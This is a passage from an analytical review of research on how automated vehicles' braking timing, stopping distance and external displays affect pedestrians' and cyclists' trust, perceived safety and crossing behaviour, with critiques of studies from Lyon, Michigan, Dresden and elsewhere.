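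Lau and colleagues report that people started crossing sooner when the van braked late. But they measured each person's crossing start from the moment the van began braking, which was 0.9 seconds later in the approach in the late runs. The last column of the table adds this delay back. Most of the difference then disappears with the light off, and all of it disappears with the light pulsing.

With the pulsing Braunschweig light, participants started crossing about a second earlier, even when the car braked late. The Alcalá light had no such effect. The most likely reasons for the difference are that the Braunschweig light came on before late braking began and that participants had learned that it meant yielding. So a display can replace early slowing as a source of information if it comes on early enough and people know what it means, but it can't replace the slowing itself. In the Alcalá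 runs, the late-braking car was still doing about 21 km/h when it was 10 m from its stopping point, compared with 15 km/h for the gently braking one.

Newer work also finds that displays play a limited role. In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) of Hunan University (not the Leeds team) showed 23 people videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h. The car braked mildly, braked aggressively, or slowed early but then kept a fairly high speed and braked harder at the end. In half the videos, a screen on the front of the car showed "please cross" in Chinese. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed, then rated their anxiety and the risk.

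Harsher braking made people more anxious and less willing to cross. The text reduced anxiety and perceived risk and made the braking style matter less. But even with the text showing, people were less willing to cross when the car braked aggressively than when it braked mildly, from three seconds before it stopped until one second after.

The car that slowed early but braked hard at the end helps separate the effect of early braking from that of gentle braking. Without the text, people were even less willing to cross in front of this car three seconds before it stopped than in front of the aggressive car. In interviews, they said it had first seemed to be yielding but then kept going too fast for them to be sure. Braking early was therefore not enough to reassure them when the rest of the approach didn't suggest that the car would yield. The participants were in their twenties and watched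 the car on a screen, so the finding needs to be tested on a street.

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) included cyclists but did not vary the braking. In virtual reality, 40 people, as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, encountered automated vehicles that yielded to them, with and without a pulsing light band that nobody had explained to them. The light raised average trust from 2.97 to 3.72 on a 5-point scale and perceived safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to 3. Cyclists felt less safe than pedestrians overall.

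The light had no significant effect on how long pedestrians waited before stepping into the road, and cyclists took slightly longer to enter the junction when the light was on. As in Alcalá, a display affected people's stated views more than their behaviour. Waiting time was a crude measure, though, because pedestrians had to wait about 18 seconds before the scripted vehicle arrived to let them cross.

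Virtual reality may also make displays look more useful than they are. When Martín Serrano and colleagues rebuilt the Alcalá crossing in a headset, people felt less safe there than on the real road when the light was off, and they let the car come closer before deciding to cross. With the light on, both differences largely disappeared. Displays may therefore help in a headset partly because a simulated car's movement is hard to read.

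### When the display and the movement disagree

A display can mislead people even when it shows nothing false. In Braunschweig, the steady light meant only that the van was automated, and the van braked as usual, but people rated its behaviour as less safe with the steady light than with no light at all (4.42 compared with 4.88). Lau and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to expect a pulsing light from a yielding van and became uneasy when the light stayed steady.

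The opposite mismatch, a display that signals a stop before the vehicle slows, is more dangerous. In the late runs with the pulsing light, seven participants set off before the van had begun to brake, relying only on the light. At 30 km/h, a van 20 m away reaches the crossing point in 2.4 seconds if it doesn't slow down. The van yielded every time and nobody was hurt, but a fault in the display or a change of plan by the driving system would have left them in its path. Participants had been told to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a street.

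Lau and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 test by Dey and colleagues, in which participants relied on the vehicle's movement when signalling their willingness to cross. Those participants never crossed, so the two results are hard to compare. An earlier online study by Lau's team included vehicles whose display contradicted their movement. According to Tian, Luo and Tan's summary of that study, people may trust the display too much in such cases and pay too little attention to the movement.

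Relying on the light alone is less risky when a vehicle brakes early, because the light and the slowing can start together and people can check one against the other. If the light comes on first to make up for late braking, people can't make that check while the vehicle is moving fastest. Even an accurate light can mislead some pedestrians. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) reports that pedestrians on multi-lane roads sometimes acted on a yielding signal from a vehicle in the next lane.

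## The Lyon study: the shape of braking, the stopping distance and the pedestrian's age

The cars in Leeds and Alcalá braked at a constant rate until they stopped. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) varied how hard the car braked as it slowed and how far from the pedestrian it stopped. The team, at Université Gustave Eiffel in Bron, near Lyon, recruited 20 younger adults (average age 25) and 20 older adults (average age 67.5).

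Age was worth studying because people over 65 make up nearly half of the pedestrians killed in France but less than a fifth of the population, according to official figures cited in *Comprendre et améliorer les décisions de traversée de rue des piétons âgés* (Dommes, 2017).

### Eight ways to yield

Participants wore a virtual reality headset and stood on the pavement of a road with no zebra crossing. A random number of cars drove past, then an automated car stopped for them. They did not cross, but when the simulation froze they rated the safety of the car's braking from 0 (totally unsafe) to 100 (totally safe). They also took the role of passengers and rated the same manoeuvres from the driver's seat of a simulator, which moved a little to imitate braking as the car yielded to a virtual pedestrian.

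The eight manoeuvres combined four shapes of braking with two stopping distances, 5 m and 2 m from the person. In the even shape, the car slowed steadily over 28 m. In the strong-then-soft shape, it braked firmly and then eased off, which the team thought would help pedestrians notice when braking began. The soft-then-strong shape was the reverse, and the team expected it to be more comfortable for passengers. In the emergency shape, the car held its speed until 8 m before its stopping point and then braked as hard as a real car can, as automatic emergency braking does when someone steps out, although here the person was waiting on the pavement.

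The first three shapes copy human drivers observed in a 30 km/h zone, so the car probably approached at about 30 km/h. At that speed, stopping evenly over 28 m takes a deceleration of 1.2 m/s², and the emergency stop over 8 m takes 4.3 m/s². A real car can brake at about 9 m/s², according to *Recommandations en termes de besoins de communication avec les autres usagers* (Tattegrain, Mignot and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from a French research project on automated cars. The simulated car therefore either braked at only about half the real limit or approached faster than 30 km/h. If it braked at 9 m/s² and stopped in 8 m, it must have been travelling at √(2 × 9 × 8) = 12 m/s, or 43 km/h, and the even braking would have been 2.6 m/s². In both cases the emergency braking was 3.5 times as hard as the even braking, because 28 m is 3.5 times 8 m.

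The next table shows each car from 28 m before its stopping point, with an assumed initial speed of 30 km/h. The rates for the two mixed shapes are only examples, chosen so that those cars also stop in 28 m.

| Shape | Deceleration rate | Speed 18 m before the stop | Time from the 28 m mark to the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.2 m/s² | 24 km/h | 6.7 s |
| Strong then soft | 2.5 m/s², then 0.5 m/s² | 16 km/h | 10.1 s |
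| Soft then strong | 0.5 m/s², then 2.5 m/s² | 28 km/h | 5.2 s |
| Emergency | 4.3 m/s² over the last 8 m | 30 km/h | 4.3 s |

The first three cars start braking at the same point, but after 10 m one has lost nearly half its speed and another has barely slowed. Two cars that start braking at the same point can therefore give a pedestrian very different amounts of notice.

### What people rated as safe

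Both age groups felt safer, as pedestrians and as passengers, when the car stopped 5 m away than when it stopped 2 m away. This comparison is cleaner than most between early and late braking, because the car brakes in the same way and only where it brakes changes. It also starts braking 3 m sooner, but at 30 km/h that is about a third of a second.

Tattegrain and colleagues recommend that developers set a stopping distance for the pedestrian's comfort, on top of what the car needs to avoid a collision. They base this on expert opinion and do not specify a number. Since 2018, French towns have been able to mark a buffer zone of 2 to 5 m between stopped vehicles and a zebra crossing. The Lyon study tested the same range, and ratings were better towards the upper end.

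When the car stopped 5 m away, the even, strong-then-soft and soft-then-strong braking shapes all scored above 80. On this evidence, the shape of the braking hardly affects perceived safety as long as the car brakes over a long enough distance and stops far enough away.

That conclusion calls for caution, because scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room for a difference to appear. Participants also gave them after the car had stopped, when they no longer had any doubt about what it would do. One rating at the end can miss doubts that people had during the approach, like those in the Hunan video experiment. The Lyon researchers had once planned to record how safe crossing seemed throughout the approach. *Development of an Immersive Simulation Platform to Study Interactions between Automated Vehicles* (Lévêque, Bellet and colleagues, 2020) describes a joystick that participants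 would push forward as crossing came to seem safer and pull back as it came to seem more dangerous. This would have shown when each shape of braking began to reassure people.

Emergency braking scored much lower, with passengers giving it 31 on average when the car stopped 2 m from the pedestrian. As in Leeds and Alcalá, the braking that came later was also harder. The high score for strong-then-soft braking suggests that passengers accept some firmness if it comes early, though that car never braked as hard as the emergency one.

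### Comfort or missed danger?

As pedestrians, older people gave the emergency stop at 5 m a score of 67, and younger people gave it 51. For the stop at 2 m, the older group's score was 15 points higher than the younger group's. From inside the car, older people rated the 5 m stop 36 points lower and the 2 m stop 22 points lower than they had as pedestrians. Younger people gave similar ratings from both positions.

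Bellet and colleagues conclude that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abruptly a car is braking. Inside the car, they can feel abrupt braking and rate it as unsafe. This explanation fits earlier research the team cites, which shows that older people have more difficulty judging the speed of approaching vehicles and choosing safe gaps in traffic.

But the 36-point difference overstates the problem, because part of it seems to come from how older people reacted as passengers. If younger people rated the emergency stop at 5 m about 51 both on the pavement and in the car, older people rated it roughly 16 points higher on the pavement and 20 points lower in the car. Older passengers also gave lower ratings than younger ones to the even braking that ended 2 m from the pedestrian, though it wasn't abrupt. They may be more uneasy about being driven by a computer, or about ending up close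 to someone. Only the 16-point difference on the pavement could be due to older people missing the danger.

Those 16 points could also reflect comfort. The pedestrian was standing on the pavement, the car stopped 5 m short, and nothing bad happened. Someone who saw how hard the car was braking could still call that fairly safe. But if older people were more relaxed about automated cars in general, they should also have rated gentle braking higher than younger people did. The age differences that the team reports for pedestrians concern emergency braking. This isn't decisive, since ratings for the gentle manoeuvres were already close to the top of the scale.

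Whatever the reason for the higher rating, it doesn't reflect the loss of measured safety. At 30 km/h, a car covers 5 m in 0.6 seconds, so if the emergency car had detected the pedestrian 0.6 seconds later, it would have used up the whole gap. It couldn't have made up for the delay by braking harder, as a gently braking car could, because it was already braking at its limit.

Evidence from people who actually crossed makes missed danger more plausible. *AUTOMA PIED* (2020) tested 30 younger people (average age 29) and 30 older people (average age 75) in a street-crossing simulator with two lanes of traffic. The automated cars always stopped for the pedestrian, and the conventional cars never did. In mixed traffic, participants accepted shorter gaps, and these crossings often ended in a simulated collision with a conventional car in the far lane. Both age groups made this mistake, older people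 more often, and high speeds made it worse. When both lanes had automated cars, participants were overcautious. They set off later and took longer to cross, especially when the cars came close before braking.

The older participants in that simulator were clearly not just more comfortable, since their judgements led to more collisions. But misjudging a car that keeps going is a different error from failing to see how hard a car is braking. Repeating the video experiment by Trommler and colleagues with older people would test this directly. Until someone does, the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap is that older pedestrians miss the danger, and developers should not take their high ratings as approval of late braking.

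### What the display changed

Participants then repeated all eight manoeuvres with an external display. A panel on the grille showed a red pedestrian while the car cruised, a black hand on an amber square while it slowed, and a green pedestrian with the words "Veuillez traverser" ("please cross") once it stopped. Lights also projected a blinking amber crosswalk onto the road during braking and a green one after the stop.

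The order of the manoeuvres stayed much the same, and the 5 m stops still ranked above the 2 m ones. Even and strong-then-soft braking now also scored above 80 with the 2 m stop. The age gap for pedestrians shrank from 15 points to 10 for the emergency stop at 2 m and was no longer significant for the emergency stop at 5 m.

Bellet and colleagues take this to mean that the display helped older people recognise dangerous braking. The narrower gap alone doesn't establish that, because younger people's ratings may have risen instead of older people's falling. A rise would mean that the display made a late, hard stop feel safer than it was. The display also didn't show how hard the car was braking, since the same amber hand appeared in every case. An attentive person could have noticed that the amber phase lasted about two seconds in an emergency stop instead of nearly seven, but people seem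 unlikely to judge braking from how long a pictogram is shown.

A bigger problem is that, in each role, everyone rated the eight manoeuvres first without the display and then with it. The team found no effect of starting as a pedestrian rather than a passenger, but this check can't separate the effect of the display from that of practice. By the time participants saw the display, they had already watched the same car stop for them eight times, plus a few more in training.

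Older people rated emergency braking more generously than younger people did, but as pedestrians they were more reluctant to share the road with an automated car that had no display. They put their acceptance of such a car at 56 out of 100, compared with 72 among younger people. For a car with the display, their acceptance was 93.

### Hard first braking and the dip of the nose

The Lyon ratings can't show whether, as the team had hoped, the firm start of strong-then-soft braking made it clear sooner that the car was yielding. Researchers in interACT, a European research project, measured this in an earlier experiment, in 2019. They placed 30 people at the kerb of a virtual street where convoys of vehicles drove past at 30 km/h. One vehicle slowed for them in one of three braking patterns, and the researchers recorded how people crossed. Pedestrians took less time to understand that the vehicle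 was yielding when it braked hard at first.

The same experiment varied the vehicle's pitch, the forward tilt that makes a car's nose dip when it brakes. The nose dips because weight shifts onto the front wheels, and the dip grows with the deceleration rate, so a car braking at 2.5 m/s² dips about twice as far as one braking at 1.2 m/s². The dip is a useful cue because it appears as soon as braking begins, whereas a person has to watch for a while to see a change of speed. A car with active suspension could also dip its nose earlier or further than braking alone would. The experiment had four pitch conditions, and an early or stronger dip affected crossing more when the vehicle was also braking defensively.

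The researchers did not recommend artificial pitch, because pedestrians connect the dip with the way the car is moving. Their caution seems right, since an exaggerated dip makes soft braking look harder than it is and could mislead people in the same way as a display that signals a stop before the car slows.

### How smooth should early braking be?

The two experiments suggest that "early and smooth" is incomplete advice. A firm first phase helped people understand sooner in the interACT experiment, and in Lyon strong-then-soft braking felt about as safe as even braking when the car stopped 5 m away. Developers could therefore help people understand somewhat sooner without making them feel less safe. This is an inference, because neither team reported both measures for the same approaches, and the firm phases may have differed in strength.

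It does fit the earlier evidence that gentle braking is easy to miss unless people can watch it for several seconds. A firm start should therefore matter most when the approach is short or the pedestrian looks up late. Firm braking can stay below the level of severe evasive action, as in the example above, where braking at 2.5 m/s² for 1.7 seconds cuts the car's speed from 30 to 15 km/h.

Because of the long soft phase that follows, the strong-then-soft car takes 10.1 seconds to stop, compared with 6.7 for the evenly braking car, so a pedestrian who waits for a complete stop waits longer. Many people don't wait. Tattegrain and colleagues report a trial on an open road in which 28 people crossed in front of a car that approached at 40 km/h and began to brake about 25 m away. At a zebra crossing, they set off on average 1.46 seconds before the car stopped, when it would still have been doing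 about 13 km/h if it braked evenly. Without a zebra crossing, the average was 0.6 seconds. Participants in Lyon had no zebra crossing and never had to decide when to go, so their ratings don't show whether they would have crossed during the soft phase or waited for the car to stop.

Traffic behind the car also limits how firmly it can start braking. Tattegrain and colleagues put the maximum braking of an electric scooter at 3 m/s², a third of a car's, because its small wheels and high centre of gravity make it unstable. If a car started braking at 2.5 m/s², a scooter rider close behind would have to brake at close to the scooter's limit.

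Under the same recommendations, automated cars should brake roughly as human drivers do, so that pedestrians can rely on experience. Human drivers approaching a pedestrian crossing on a 50 km/h road slow down well in advance, hold a steady speed for a while, and brake again late. The early slowing is a good model for an automated car, but the rest of the pattern is harder to recommend. A driver holding a steady speed may be waiting to see what the pedestrian does, and can wave them across in the meantime. An automated car that is already going to yield gains nothing by holding its speed, and doing so could leave people unsure, as the car that slowed early in the Hunan videos did.

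## The Michigan study: does careful driving build trust?

The Lyon participants rated how safe a single stop looked just after watching it. Trust also includes what people expect of the next car, before they see it stop. Jayaraman and colleagues measured trust in a 2019 experiment at the University of Michigan. Thirty people, 28 of them students, crossed a virtual street in front of automated vehicles that drove defensively, normally or aggressively.

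### Three styles of driving

Participants wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry three numbered balls across the street, one at a time, which took six crossings. The team chose this errand so that people would think about the balls rather than how they crossed. The street was one-way, with two lanes and a crosswalk. Everyone did the errand six times, twice for each driving style: once with a traffic light and once without.

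The cars had nobody inside and approached at 56 km/h, three or five seconds apart. Their behavior then depended on where the person was.

| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacts | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Speed past someone waiting to cross | 14 km/h | 25 km/h | 56 km/h |
| Response to someone in the other lane | Stops | Slows to 25 km/h | None |
| Distance from someone in its own lane when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |
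| Deceleration needed for that stop | 2.6 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² | 13.5 m/s² |

The last row is calculated from the other settings, assuming constant braking from full speed. No real car could make the aggressive stop. A car braking from 10 m away at about 9 m/s², the real limit, would still hit the person at about 29 km/h. The simulated cars always stopped for someone in their lane, but the team did not tell participants that they would.

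The driving styles differed in much more than the timing of braking. Defensive cars slowed for people waiting to cross, while aggressive cars drove past. Careful participants may never have seen an aggressive car brake. In a five-second gap, the next car was about 78 m away and took 4.4 seconds to come within 10 m. People needed about 3.9 seconds to cross, so anyone who set off promptly would already have crossed by then. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing cars that slow for people with cars that don't than to comparing early and late braking.

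### What the trust scores showed

After each errand, participants rated their trust in the cars and how aggressively the cars had driven, both from 1 to 7. The average aggressiveness rating was 2.67 for the defensive style, 3.44 for the normal one and 4.24 for the aggressive one. The differences were significant, but even the aggressive cars scored near the middle of the scale. Trust averaged 5.68 across all conditions, so people mostly trusted these cars.

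The team then modelled how trust depended on rated aggressiveness and the traffic light. People trusted cars less when they found them more aggressive (coefficient −1.08) and more when there was a light (0.41). Aggressiveness also reduced trust by less when there was a light (interaction coefficient 0.40). All three effects were highly significant.

The size of these effects is less clear. The text of the paper gives −0.17 for aggressiveness and 0.53 for the traffic light, perhaps from a simpler model without the interaction. If those figures are in points on the scales, the gap in rated aggressiveness between the defensive and aggressive styles would correspond to about a quarter of a point of trust, or half the effect of a traffic light.

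A bigger problem is that the main tests used people's ratings of aggressiveness rather than the driving style the team had assigned. The team argues that trust depends on how people perceive the driving. That is reasonable, but using ratings gives up the main advantage of an experiment, because someone already uneasy about automated cars may rate them as both aggressive and untrustworthy. Trust had a correlation of −0.47 with rated aggressiveness but only −0.08 with the assigned driving style. The paper doesn't explain how it turned three styles into one number, so the second figure isn't decisive. Still, the evidence that defensive driving itself raised trust is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

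The effect of the traffic light is easier to believe, since a car must stop at a red light however it has been driving. But a red light also made cars stop while the person was still at the kerb, whereas without a light, no car stopped until someone stepped into the road. People may have trusted the cars more at the light because they could watch them stop before taking any risk.

For a master's thesis, *Comparison of VRU Perception of the Driving Behaviour*, Vollmer (2022) ran a small virtual reality trial in Munich and did not find the interaction between aggressiveness and traffic lights (p = 0.553). The sample was too small to overturn the Michigan result, but the interaction still needs to be replicated in a larger study.

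### The argument from uncertainty

The Michigan team explains its results through uncertainty, an argument it first made in *Trust in AV* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2018), a short report on the same experiment. A person at the kerb doesn't know whether the car will stop, stop far enough away, or stay stopped. People dislike this uncertainty and look for information to reduce it. A car that slows early gives them that information sooner, so they find it easier to predict and therefore trust it more. A traffic light gives them similar information, so driving style should matter less when there is one.

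The team tested only the two ends of this chain. They varied the driving and the light and measured trust, but not how uncertain people were. The Leeds study supports one of the steps in between, that early braking makes yielding easier to recognise, but neither experiment measured every step in the same people.

Another explanation fits the Michigan results equally well. Participants may have trusted the defensive car because it was slower and stopped farther away, which made it seem less likely to hurt them, even if they were no more certain what it would do.

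The argument also needs correcting, because less uncertainty should raise trust only if people learn that the car will yield. The team defines trust as the attitude that the car will help, and a car that never gives way is perfectly predictable but does nothing to help a pedestrian cross.

An experiment at Clemson University offers some support for this correction. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles*, Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2024) had 50 people cross a virtual multi-lane road with no crosswalk. Cars with a blue signal never yielded, and cars with a yellow signal yielded only to someone who had entered their path. People who thought the yellow signal was accurate gained more trust in the cars over the session, but those who thought the blue signal was accurate did not gain significantly more.

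People may also interpret an automated car's braking differently from a human driver's. In Vollmer's interviews, participants tended to see a human driver's behaviour as intentional, but explained an automated car's behaviour by how early its sensors had recognised them. If that holds more widely, early slowing builds trust mainly by showing people that the car has detected them.

### Trusting a car and acting as if you do

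Researchers can't observe an attitude such as trust directly, so Jayaraman and colleagues also recorded what they call trusting behaviour, meaning anything a person does that leaves them exposed to the car's actions for longer. They expected people who trusted the cars more to wait less, walk more slowly and let the cars come closer. They also expected these people to jaywalk more, which here means crossing against the light or away from the crosswalk.

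| Behaviour | Expected with more trust | Found, per unit of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car on entering its lane | Shorter | Shorter (−0.38 on a log scale) |
| Time spent jaywalking | Longer | Longer (0.17 on a log scale) |
| Waiting time | Shorter | 4.3 s longer |
| Time for the whole errand | Shorter | 32 s longer |
| Crossing time | Longer | No significant relation |
| Crossing speed | Slower | No significant relation |

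The team suggests that people who trusted the cars waited longer because they felt less hurried. The traffic light is a simpler explanation. These tests used the average trust in each condition, and trust was higher in the conditions with a light. People who use a light have to wait for it to change, which also makes the errand longer. When they step out, a stopped car is only a few metres away. People can cross against a light only in the conditions that have one. The light could therefore have produced all four significant results, whether or not trust affected anyone's behaviour.

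Only part of this problem applies to the eye-tracking results, because the team analysed each driving style separately. People who trusted the cars more looked at approaching cars less while crossing. The correlation was −0.23 for defensive, −0.34 for normal and −0.25 for aggressive driving, and the last two were significant. While waiting, people who trusted the cars more spent more time looking straight ahead, with correlations of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.27 respectively.

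These links are too weak to judge a person's trust from their gaze. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The comparison between driving styles even points the other way. People spent 25% of their time looking at approaching cars when the cars drove defensively and 13% when they drove aggressively. If looking away meant trust, people would have trusted the aggressive cars most. The difference is probably because slow cars stayed in view longer.

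### When bad driving doesn't stop people crossing

A hidden-driver study on the Stanford campus seems to contradict the Michigan findings. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat and fitted the car with fake sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. They filmed 67 people who encountered the car and interviewed 30, of whom 26 believed it was driving itself.

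On the first day, the car drove conservatively. On the second, it approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Some people hesitated, but only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. Of the 13 interviewees who described its driving style, 12 used positive words such as "safe" and "smooth".

People in this study tolerated the driving without necessarily trusting the car. Some who crossed said they had felt uncomfortable or had kept an eye on the car. One said they would have reacted much more negatively to a human driver but found the automated car interesting. The researchers didn't use a trust scale, and they compared two days rather than assigning driving styles at random. The study does show that people may cross normally in front of a car that brakes late, so normal crossing is poor evidence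 that the car's braking is acceptable.

*Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether trust predicts crossing. In virtual reality, twenty people decided whether to cross between two cars travelling at 30 km/h, 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart. The second car yielded in half of the trials, always braking in the same way.

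Everyone crossed when the car yielded, so the analysis of crossing decisions used only the trials in which it didn't yield. Each extra point of trust on a 7-point scale multiplied the odds of crossing by 1.10, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The shorter gap multiplied the odds by 0.08. Trust also didn't significantly predict when people set off or how much time they had to spare when they reached the other side.

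This is a weak test of trust because participants rated their trust only once, at the end, and the questions were about automated vehicles in general. Eight of the 20 did not think the cars were automated. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link like the one between trust and shorter gaps in *Wait or cross?*, which had 603 participants.

People who believed the cars were automated also left safety margins about 0.3 seconds shorter than the others did, although their trust scores were no higher. Beliefs about automated cars may therefore affect safety margins in ways a trust questionnaire doesn't measure.

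### Braking style or repeated encounters?

Trust can also grow when braking style stays the same. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to cross a road as often as they safely could for 20 minutes. The road had a zebra crossing but no traffic light, and commercial robotaxis drove on it alongside ordinary traffic. Pony.ai supplied another automated car that drove past repeatedly, with a safety driver who never intervened.

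The team reports that trust rose, and that after the crossings it depended more strongly on how safe people felt interacting with automated vehicles. The non-significant effect of time in the statistical table (p = 0.2) does not contradict the reported rise. In the model, the rise can vary with the safety score, so that p-value applies only to someone who scored zero, and the scale starts at 1. A more serious problem is that people answered the safety questions after the crossings, so those answers and the final trust ratings may reflect the same good experience.

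In the Clemson experiment, average attitude towards automated vehicles rose from 2.92 to 3.80 on a 5-point scale, and trust in their ability to detect and respond to pedestrians rose from 3.09 to 3.64. These gains came after encounters with cars that didn't yield or made people step out first, so early slowing can't explain them. Confidence also rose at Alcalá, where everyone experienced both gentle and late braking. None of the three studies had a comparison group that answered the questions twice without encountering the cars, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

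Some people still distrust driverless cars after years of sharing streets with them. *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 52 residents of US cities where such cars operate. Nineteen expressed trust in the cars and 19 expressed distrust. Twenty-four described getting used to the cars, but 18 found them unpredictable, and those who did were also more likely to distrust them. Interviewees chose what to bring up, so these numbers don't show how common each view is among residents.

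One interviewee felt sure that a car would slow for them "because it always slows down the same way". This person's trust came from both the slowing and its repetition, which are hard to separate outside an experiment. The Michigan team balanced the order of its conditions, so growing familiarity shouldn't explain the differences between driving styles. But those differences look small next to the gains from exposure at Alcalá, which were about one point on a 7-point scale. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differed.

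Repeated safe encounters therefore probably build trust more than braking style does, and early slowing probably matters most to people with little experience of the cars. The uncertainty argument also supports this, because a car that always brakes late but always stops becomes predictable too, so early braking should lose some of its advantage as people get used to the cars. Testing this would require comparing early and late braking in two groups with the same number of encounters, which none of these studies did.

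### When people trust a car too much

Trust is excessive when someone relies on a car to do something it can't do or does unreliably. For example, participants who stepped in front of the aggressive Michigan car learned that it would stop from 56 km/h within 9 m, but anyone who relied on that on a street would be hit.

Even when people's experience of a car is accurate, they can become confident long before they have seen enough to know how often it fails. If a car stops every time in n independent encounters, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Each Michigan participant crossed 36 times, so even if the car stopped every time, its failure rate could be as high as about 8%. After 1,000 safe encounters, it could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

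Ten of Nordhoff's interviewees talked about road users taking advantage of automated cars, for example by cutting them off or stepping out to make them stop. Interviewees who expressed trust were more likely to mention this. A cautious car may therefore earn trust that leads some people to take risks, which would reduce the safety gained from its caution.

In the robotaxi study, people who reported more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking for traffic, trusted automated vehicles more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people had learned trust from cars that responded safely to their mistakes. If so, the link should have grown stronger after the 20 minutes of crossing, but the team's final model shows no such change. Whatever the cause, it is worrying that people who are more likely to step out carelessly also tend to trust the vehicles more.

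People may also extend their trust from one system to another. Twenty-eight of Nordhoff's interviewees mentioned reports of fatal crashes, mostly involving Tesla's partially automated system, which a human driver must supervise. Such reports made people see automated driving in general as riskier. If trust spreads in the same way, someone used to careful robotaxis might step out in front of a car whose driver is not paying attention.

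Jayaraman and colleagues propose that cars estimate pedestrians' trust from their gaze and waiting time, then drive more aggressively towards people who seem too trusting. This is a bad idea because a person who isn't looking at the car may be distracted or unable to see it, not trusting. Braking late would then leave less room for error with the people least likely to notice the danger.

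## The Dresden studies: cyclists, pedestrians and turning vehicles

In the Leeds, Alcalá, Lyon and Michigan studies, the cars drove straight ahead, so people could take slowing as a sign that a car might stop. A turning car has to slow down whether or not it is going to stop. For her doctoral thesis at Dresden University of Technology, *Interaction at Intersections*, Anna Marie Harkin studied how pedestrians and cyclists respond to turning cars, using two video experiments and a field study in Munich. One of the video experiments compared early and late braking from a cyclist's position, which very little other research has done.

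### Why slowing is ambiguous before a turn

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking at 2.1 m/s², 46 m before the point where it would stop to yield. If it yields, it keeps braking to a standstill. If it turns without yielding, it brakes at the same rate until it is slow enough for the corner, say 18 km/h, and then holds that speed.

| Distance from the stopping point | Car that yields | Car that turns without waiting |
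|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | 33 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 10 m | 23 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 6 m | 18 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 3 m | 13 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 0 m | 0 km/h | 18 km/h |

The two cars move identically for the first 40 m (4.2 seconds) and begin to differ only 2.4 seconds before the yielding car stops. Tau-dot, the visual cue from the Leeds study, is also the same for both cars until then, so it can't distinguish them any sooner. The indicator shows that a car will turn but not who will go first.

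Traffic rules don't remove the doubt either. In Germany, turning drivers must give way to cyclists going straight on. *Analysis of Implicit Communication of Motorists and Cyclists in Intersection* (Zhang, Dotzauer and Schießl, 2022) examined 206 close encounters between right-turning drivers and cyclists at a junction in Braunschweig where both had a green light. In 29 (14%), the driver still went first.

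The team also calculated whether the car or the cyclist would cross first, and by how many seconds, if both kept their speed and path. Before the stop line, the cars were generally on course to cross first, including those whose drivers later gave way. Yielding drivers began to lose that lead only about 20 to 30 m before the two paths met, a distance a car at 30 km/h covers in 2.4 to 3.6 seconds. So cyclists already have to deal with finding out late whether a human driver will give way.

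### Four left turns seen from a bicycle

*Implicit communication in cyclist-vehicle interaction* (2024) reports an experiment in which 42 people used a bicycle set-up in a laboratory and watched videos from the viewpoint of a cyclist riding straight through a junction. An oncoming vehicle turned left across their path in one of four ways. The videos presented it either as automated or as driven by a person. Participants rated how much risk they expected, how safe they felt and whether they would keep cycling.

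| What the vehicle did | Name in the paper | Expected risk | Perceived safety | Intention to keep cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked early and continuously to let the cyclist through | Passive yield | Lowest | Highest | Strongest |
| Braked later and harder to let the cyclist through | Active yield | Higher than with early braking | Lower than with early braking | Weaker than with early braking |
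| Accelerated and cleared the path before the cyclist arrived | No yield | Higher than with late braking | No lower than with late braking | No weaker than with late braking |
| Turned so that the two would collide | Collision | Highest | Lowest | Weakest |

Early, continuous braking therefore did best on every measure, even though the vehicle that braked late also gave way. The collision course came last, which shows that people could recognise real danger in the videos.

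The result extends the preference for early braking to cyclists and to a manoeuvre in which slowing is ambiguous. As in the earlier studies, though, the car that braked earlier also braked more gently. Another possible reason for the preference applies only to turns. Once a car is moving more slowly than the corner requires, it starts to look different from one that will turn without waiting, and a car that brakes early can reach that speed sooner. Participants may have preferred early braking more because it showed who would go first than because it looked calm.

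Whether the vehicle was automated made little difference, with one exception. When the vehicle braked early, participants were less certain that they would keep cycling if it was automated than if a person was driving it. The experiment did not test why. The reason may be that a cyclist can assume a human driver who slows early has seen them and is being considerate, while an automated car might be slowing for the corner, for the cyclist or for something else its sensors have detected. This explanation fits Vollmer's interviews in Munich, in which people explained an automated car's behaviour by what it had recognised.

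### Why cutting across felt no less safe than late braking

The most surprising result is that people felt no less safe with the car that accelerated than with the one that braked late, and were no less willing to keep cycling. The accelerating car broke the priority rule by turning in front of the cyclist, and people expected more risk from it.

One plausible reason is that the accelerating car ended the conflict by leaving the cyclist's path, so the cyclist no longer had to predict what it would do. When a car brakes late, the cyclist has to ride towards it while it is still moving and rely on it to stop. People could sensibly say that the accelerating car had done something risky and that they felt safe once it had gone.

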